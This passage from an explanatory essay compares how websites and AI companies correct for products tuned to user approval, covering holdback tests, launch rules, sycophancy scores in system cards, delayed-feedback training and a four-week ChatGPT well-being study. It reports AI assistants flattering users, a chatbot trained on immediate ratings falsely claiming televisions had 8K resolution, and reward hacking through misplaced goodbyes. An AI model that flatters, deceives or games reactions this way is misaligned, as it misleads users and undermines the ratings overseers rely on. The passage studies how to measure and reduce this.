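Instead of choosing between proxies, some companies have asked people whether they are satisfied with the product or with their lives. After Facebook introduced its formula for meaningful social interactions, a holdback test in 2018 found that 0.5 percent more people reported the highest level of satisfaction. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the new formula and those who had gone without it for six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2 percent fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but their general wellbeing didn't change measurably.

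Changes to ranking typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By the approximation used earlier for Bing, detecting an effect of that size takes

$$n=\left(\frac{4}{0.05}\right)^2=6{,}400$$

answers in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000. If 2 percent of users answer, the second test needs 8 million people per group. An internal Facebook document called its measures of user sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

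A product can affect wellbeing even if an experiment detects no change. If Facebook's 100,000 people were evenly split between two groups, the survey could reliably detect only effects of about 0.018 standard deviations or more. An average change of 1 percent might also be a 10 percent change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. And a survey of individual users misses anything that affects everyone at once, such as publishers changing what they write.

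Narrower questions work better. Meta asked people whether they had experienced bullying, nudity or other specific problems in the past week, and found in 2020 that recent changes to Instagram had made bullying less severe, though no less common. One workshop participant said it was possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but very hard to improve teenagers' wellbeing in general. Teams can also measure the people most at risk. YouTube's researchers described a change meant to reduce the amount of unhealthy content watched by the most exposed 5 percent of users, rather than the average for all users.

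### Few people use the controls

Platforms also let people hide topics, mute words or switch to a chronological feed. On most of the platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of users used these settings. On Twitter, between 1 and 10 percent had turned off the ranked feed. According to internal Meta documents quoted in a court case, young users found it overwhelming to change their notification settings.

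The same case shows how much the default matters. Only 0.72 percent of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. A protective setting that is off by default will therefore protect very few people. Neither figure measures how many users prefer hidden counts, because most people in both groups may never have thought about it.

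Platforms can make controls easier to find. One platform increased their use up to tenfold, partly by putting them on each post. Even rarely used controls can provide useful data, because the posts that people hide tend to be of low quality. Facebook's dislike model used this data to improve the feed for everyone, including people who had never hidden a post.

### Corrections aimed at retention

Most of these corrections help a company predict or increase retention, which is only part of what people might want from a product. Google's proxies predict daily active users, and Chou and colleagues give long-term retention and revenue as typical outcomes that a launch rule should increase. A company that predicts such an outcome perfectly can still pick the wrong version. In the invented shop that sold memberships, the confusing offer earned 15 percent more even after all the mistaken members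 had left, so a company relying on a surrogate index that predicted revenue exactly would choose that offer.

The published successes may also make users' and companies' interests look more aligned than they are. A change that made people better off but reduced their use of the product would often fail its launch review, and the company would have little reason to write about it. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that their survey question aligns user experience with platform growth, but the question is about whether people will come back, so it was designed to favour posts that bring them back.

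Facebook's tests of "worth your time" and predicted dislikes are more informative because the leaked results cover misinformation, inflammatory posts and what people thought of their feeds. Neither result includes an effect on retention. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms have reasons besides retention to care about quality, including pressure from advertisers, regulators and app stores, and their own ethical views.

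## Have these corrections been tried on assistants, and do they work?

Some of these corrections have been tried on assistants, with partial success. OpenAI and Anthropic now measure sycophancy directly and report that it is much lower in newer models. In a small experiment, an assistant gave more honest advice when its training feedback came after the outcome was known. But none of the AI companies discussed here has published results from a long holdback, the type of test that has provided the best evidence for websites.

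| Correction on websites | Counterpart for assistants | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails on launches | Bad behaviour can block a launch | Promised in 2025, effect unclear |
| Quality scores | Software grades replies for sycophancy | Large falls, by the companies' own graders |
| Less weight on misleading reactions | Less weight on hearts | One live test at Meta |
| Guardrails again, applied to each reply | Hearts count only if the reply is helpful | Untested proposal |
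| Surveys about specific items | Feedback once the outcome is known | One experiment with 200 people |
| Surveys of well-being | Questionnaires over four weeks | One randomized study, which didn't compare training methods |
| Long holdbacks and surrogate indexes | The same | No published results |

### A launch rule that can overrule an A/B test

After withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on indirect measures or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under this rule, OpenAI could have blocked the April update because a few expert testers were uneasy about it.

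The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch review, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Volunteers can describe problems that a thumbs-down doesn't identify, but they may not object to flattery, since users in the April test liked the model.

A rule based on judgment can catch problems that nobody has learned to measure, but it's easier to overrule than Spotify's fixed margins. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI follows its rule, because it publishes system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests, only for models it launched.

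### What the system cards report

GPT-5, launched in August 2025, was OpenAI's first major test of a direct correction. The company graded replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real traffic and used the grades as a training reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

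The fast model's score on the fixed messages fell by 64 percent, so the two methods roughly agree. But OpenAI gives only the relative fall in sycophancy in live traffic, not the rate, and it doesn't say how the change affected thumbs-up ratings or return visits.

The grader is a bigger concern. If the same or similar software supplied both the training reward and the test results, the test would miss the same flattery that training failed to penalize. The essay *GPT-5s Are Alive* calls the reduction in obvious flattery a large improvement, but raises the concern that this kind of training will eventually produce flattery people don't notice. A test that played no part in training, perhaps the set of Reddit conflicts described earlier, would be a better check.

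Later system cards make it hard to follow the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports on mental health and "emotional reliance" (replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT), but has no sycophancy score. These problems are related to sycophancy, but a model could pass both tests and still praise a bad business plan.

OpenAI launched the fast version of GPT-5.1 even though it did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version it replaced, both on difficult test conversations and in live A/B tests. The live result was uncertain, and OpenAI said it was investigating. The decision may have been reasonable, since the new version still did better than the one from August.

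The same thing happened in 2026 with a different measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's versions, has no section on sycophancy, but it does include long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. On self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3 percent for the previous model to 9.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI saw no increase in live tests and launched the model, promising to look into the discrepancy. The simulated conversations are deliberately extreme and may exaggerate the problem, but when the behaviour is rare, seeing no increase in live tests is weak evidence that there was none.

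OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. That doesn't show whether the model flatters adults less.

### Limiting what a reaction can earn

Facebook eventually reduced the weight of its angry emoji to zero. In its experiment with hearts, Meta tested several weights on a chatbot, and the smaller weight reduced helpfulness much less than the larger one. Han and colleagues consider trying several weights an effective way to limit the damage, though they say fully preventing reward hacking remains an open problem.

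A smaller weight reduces the reward for every heart, whether the chatbot earned it with a good answer or an empty goodbye. Meta's training also had no direct check on individual replies, because each reward model had its own set of prompts and a reply scored for hearts wasn't also scored for helpfulness.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a predicted heart only when the reply also has a high helpfulness score. If $h$ is the helpfulness score, $c$ a minimum and $p$ the predicted chance of a heart, the reward would be

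$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } h\ge c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a user types gibberish and the minimum helpfulness score is 0.5. A cheerful goodbye has a heart score of 0.6 but a helpfulness score of 0.3, so its reward is zero. Asking what the user meant has a heart score of 0.1 and a helpfulness score of 0.7, so it gets the higher reward, 0.1. If the user really is leaving, the goodbye might score 0.8 for helpfulness and keep its full reward.

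Meta hasn't tested this correction. It would probably reduce misplaced goodbyes, because most annotators would recognize them as unhelpful. It would reduce flattery less, because a helpfulness model trained on people's comparisons can learn their preference for responses that agree with them.

### Asking for feedback after the outcome

A shopper will probably rate an assistant highly just after it tells them that a television has every feature they wanted. If the claim was false, their rating would be much lower after the television was delivered. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested what happens if an assistant learns from the later rating.

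Their chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one or none. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. The score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so spending $500 when a suitable $400 model was available scored 0.8.

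Another language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In one version of the training, it judged them right after choosing what to buy, and in the other, only after learning how the purchase had turned out. Each version used 10,000 comparisons per task.

Let $U$ be the value of the purchase and $s$ the product's true features. The two kinds of feedback reward different things:

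$$\text{immediate: } E_{s\sim\text{customer's belief}}[U(s)],\qquad \text{delayed: } E_{s\sim\text{simulated outcome}}[U(s)].$$

The chatbot can raise the first by making the customer too optimistic, but not the second, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations.

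With immediate feedback, ratings rose throughout training while the value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution. With delayed feedback, ratings and value rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

The team then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained chatbots, which used prewritten replies. People rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

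| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people per chatbot, the 0.05 difference in the first ratings is well within chance. An A/B test based on ratings at the end of the chat would have shown no clear difference between the chatbots, although one left customers much worse off.

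This is good evidence that delayed feedback can work, at least for small models and a task with a clear right answer. The chatbot also hallucinated less on general tests after learning only from the shopping task. Its sycophancy score changed little, from 0.685 before training to 0.667 after (lower is better).

Personal advice would be harder. A simulation can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but it would have to guess how someone's partner will react to an ultimatum. Following up with real users would avoid the guessing, but it would still miss those who never find out the advice was wrong, like the Claude users described earlier who seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

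### Measuring flattery instead of approval

Anthropic has applied something like a website's quality score to Claude's advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Software then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under pressure, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

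It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The overall average alone would have hidden these higher rates. Anthropic chose to work on relationships first because they came up much more often than spirituality and produced the most sycophantic conversations in total.

Users also challenged Claude more often about relationships, in 21 percent of conversations compared with 15 percent on average for other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where people pushed back and 9 percent of those where they didn't. But this explains little of the difference between topics. If those two rates applied to relationship conversations, the overall rate would be

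$$0.21\times 18\%+0.79\times 9\%\approx 11\%,$$

far below 25 percent. Most of the excess must come from something else, perhaps from hearing only one side of a quarrel.

Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways people had pressed Claude to agree. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's published principles. To test the new models, researchers had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said.

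Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it improved on other topics too. Many other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement. The test may also favour the newer model somewhat, because researchers picked conversations in which earlier models had failed. Anthropic reports no comparable figure for Opus 4.7 in ordinary use.

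The test conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The company used these clicks to find difficult cases and judged the replies by a separate standard. A thumbs-up on a flattering answer can then help correct the model instead of rewarding the flattery. Websites benefited in a similar way from the few people who hide posts.

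The grading still depends on Anthropic's own models and the company's idea of good advice. It also covers only the conversation itself, so the researchers don't know whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next. They suggest interviewing users afterwards.

### A month with ChatGPT

The MIT and OpenAI study mentioned earlier, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tried to measure effects on people's lives. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

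In the clearest randomized result, an engaging voice with a warmer personality increased the time people spent using ChatGPT by 42 percent over text. People with that voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text.

The effects on well-being are less certain. After adjusting for time spent, people using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text. Those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. All these differences were small, at most 0.11 points on a five-point scale.

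The adjustment also weakens the benefit of randomizing, because the assigned version affected how long people used it. Six minutes a day was typical with the engaging voice but unusually long with text, so comparing people at that level means comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users. Comparing whole groups, regardless of time spent, would avoid this. OpenAI and MIT's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the engaging voice didn't lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

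Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for people's answers at or near the start. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned them to heavy use. The finding that the voices' advantages faded with heavy use has the same weakness.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, reports that the most common group among the heaviest tenth of users was the one randomly assigned the engaging voice and a free choice of topics. So design can probably push some people into heavy use, but the study can't show whether heavy use harms them, because its evidence on that question is correlational.

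On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also spent less time with others. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, and most of them used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day.

With about 327 people per voice or text group, a simple comparison could reliably detect differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. Surveying the same people before and after makes the study more sensitive, but changes to social media feeds typically moved such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The study also compared voices and topics within one product, so it didn't test whether training on reactions makes people better or worse off.

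### Why long holdbacks are hard for assistants

OpenAI replaced the August 2025 version of GPT-5's fast model on 3 October and launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November. In 2026, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June and replaced it in August. At roughly 45 days per version, OpenAI would go through eight to ten versions in the 12 to 15 months that Pandora's listeners took to adjust. A holdback group still using the first version would be missing so many changes that comparing it with other users couldn't isolate the effect of any one.

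The group would also miss safety fixes. OpenAI says its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, and withholding that update for a year would be hard to justify. The company believes users should give informed consent before joining experiments on emotional well-being. Volunteers may differ from other users, and people in crisis may be less likely to join. But ordinary A/B tests of new models can also affect well-being, so requiring consent only for studies that measure well-being may leave some harm undetected.

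If a test takes away a model someone likes, their reaction to losing it will also be mixed up with the effect of the new one. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that people need at least several months to move from one model to another. Keeping old models available would help users who are attached to them, but those who chose to keep them wouldn't be a random group.

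Google measured user learning by showing two groups different pages for months, then showing both the same page. With an assistant, the same model may still behave differently for the two groups because it can use stored memories of each user. Someone whose stored history says they're a gifted entrepreneur may keep getting praise from a model that otherwise gives frank answers. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. An experimenter could compare the groups with memory switched on and off to separate what users have learned from what the assistant has stored about them.

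The people at greatest risk are also few. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The approximation used earlier for Bing implies that reliably detecting a one-fifth rise in these rates would take about 270,000 users per group for emotional attachment and 570,000 for psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but OpenAI describes its A/B tests as relatively small and says their estimates of such rare problems have wide margins of error.

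Classification errors make this harder. If software correctly flagged the 0.15 percent but also wrongly flagged another 0.1 percent, a 20 percent rise in true cases would look like a 12 percent rise. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

A company could avoid some of these problems by holding back only the training on user reactions instead of a whole model. For each release, it would train two versions that differ only in whether user reactions count as a reward. For a year, one group of users would always get the version with that reward, and another group would always get the version without it. Both groups would receive the latest capabilities and safety fixes, and the difference between them would show the cumulative effect of training on reactions.

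This would mean running the final stage of training twice and checking both versions before each release. The extra computing may be affordable, since each of Meta's reinforcement learning runs used 256 specialized chips for one or two days, although larger models would need more. A few such experiments would also let companies test a surrogate index for assistants by checking whether early ratings or return visits predict how people are doing a year later.
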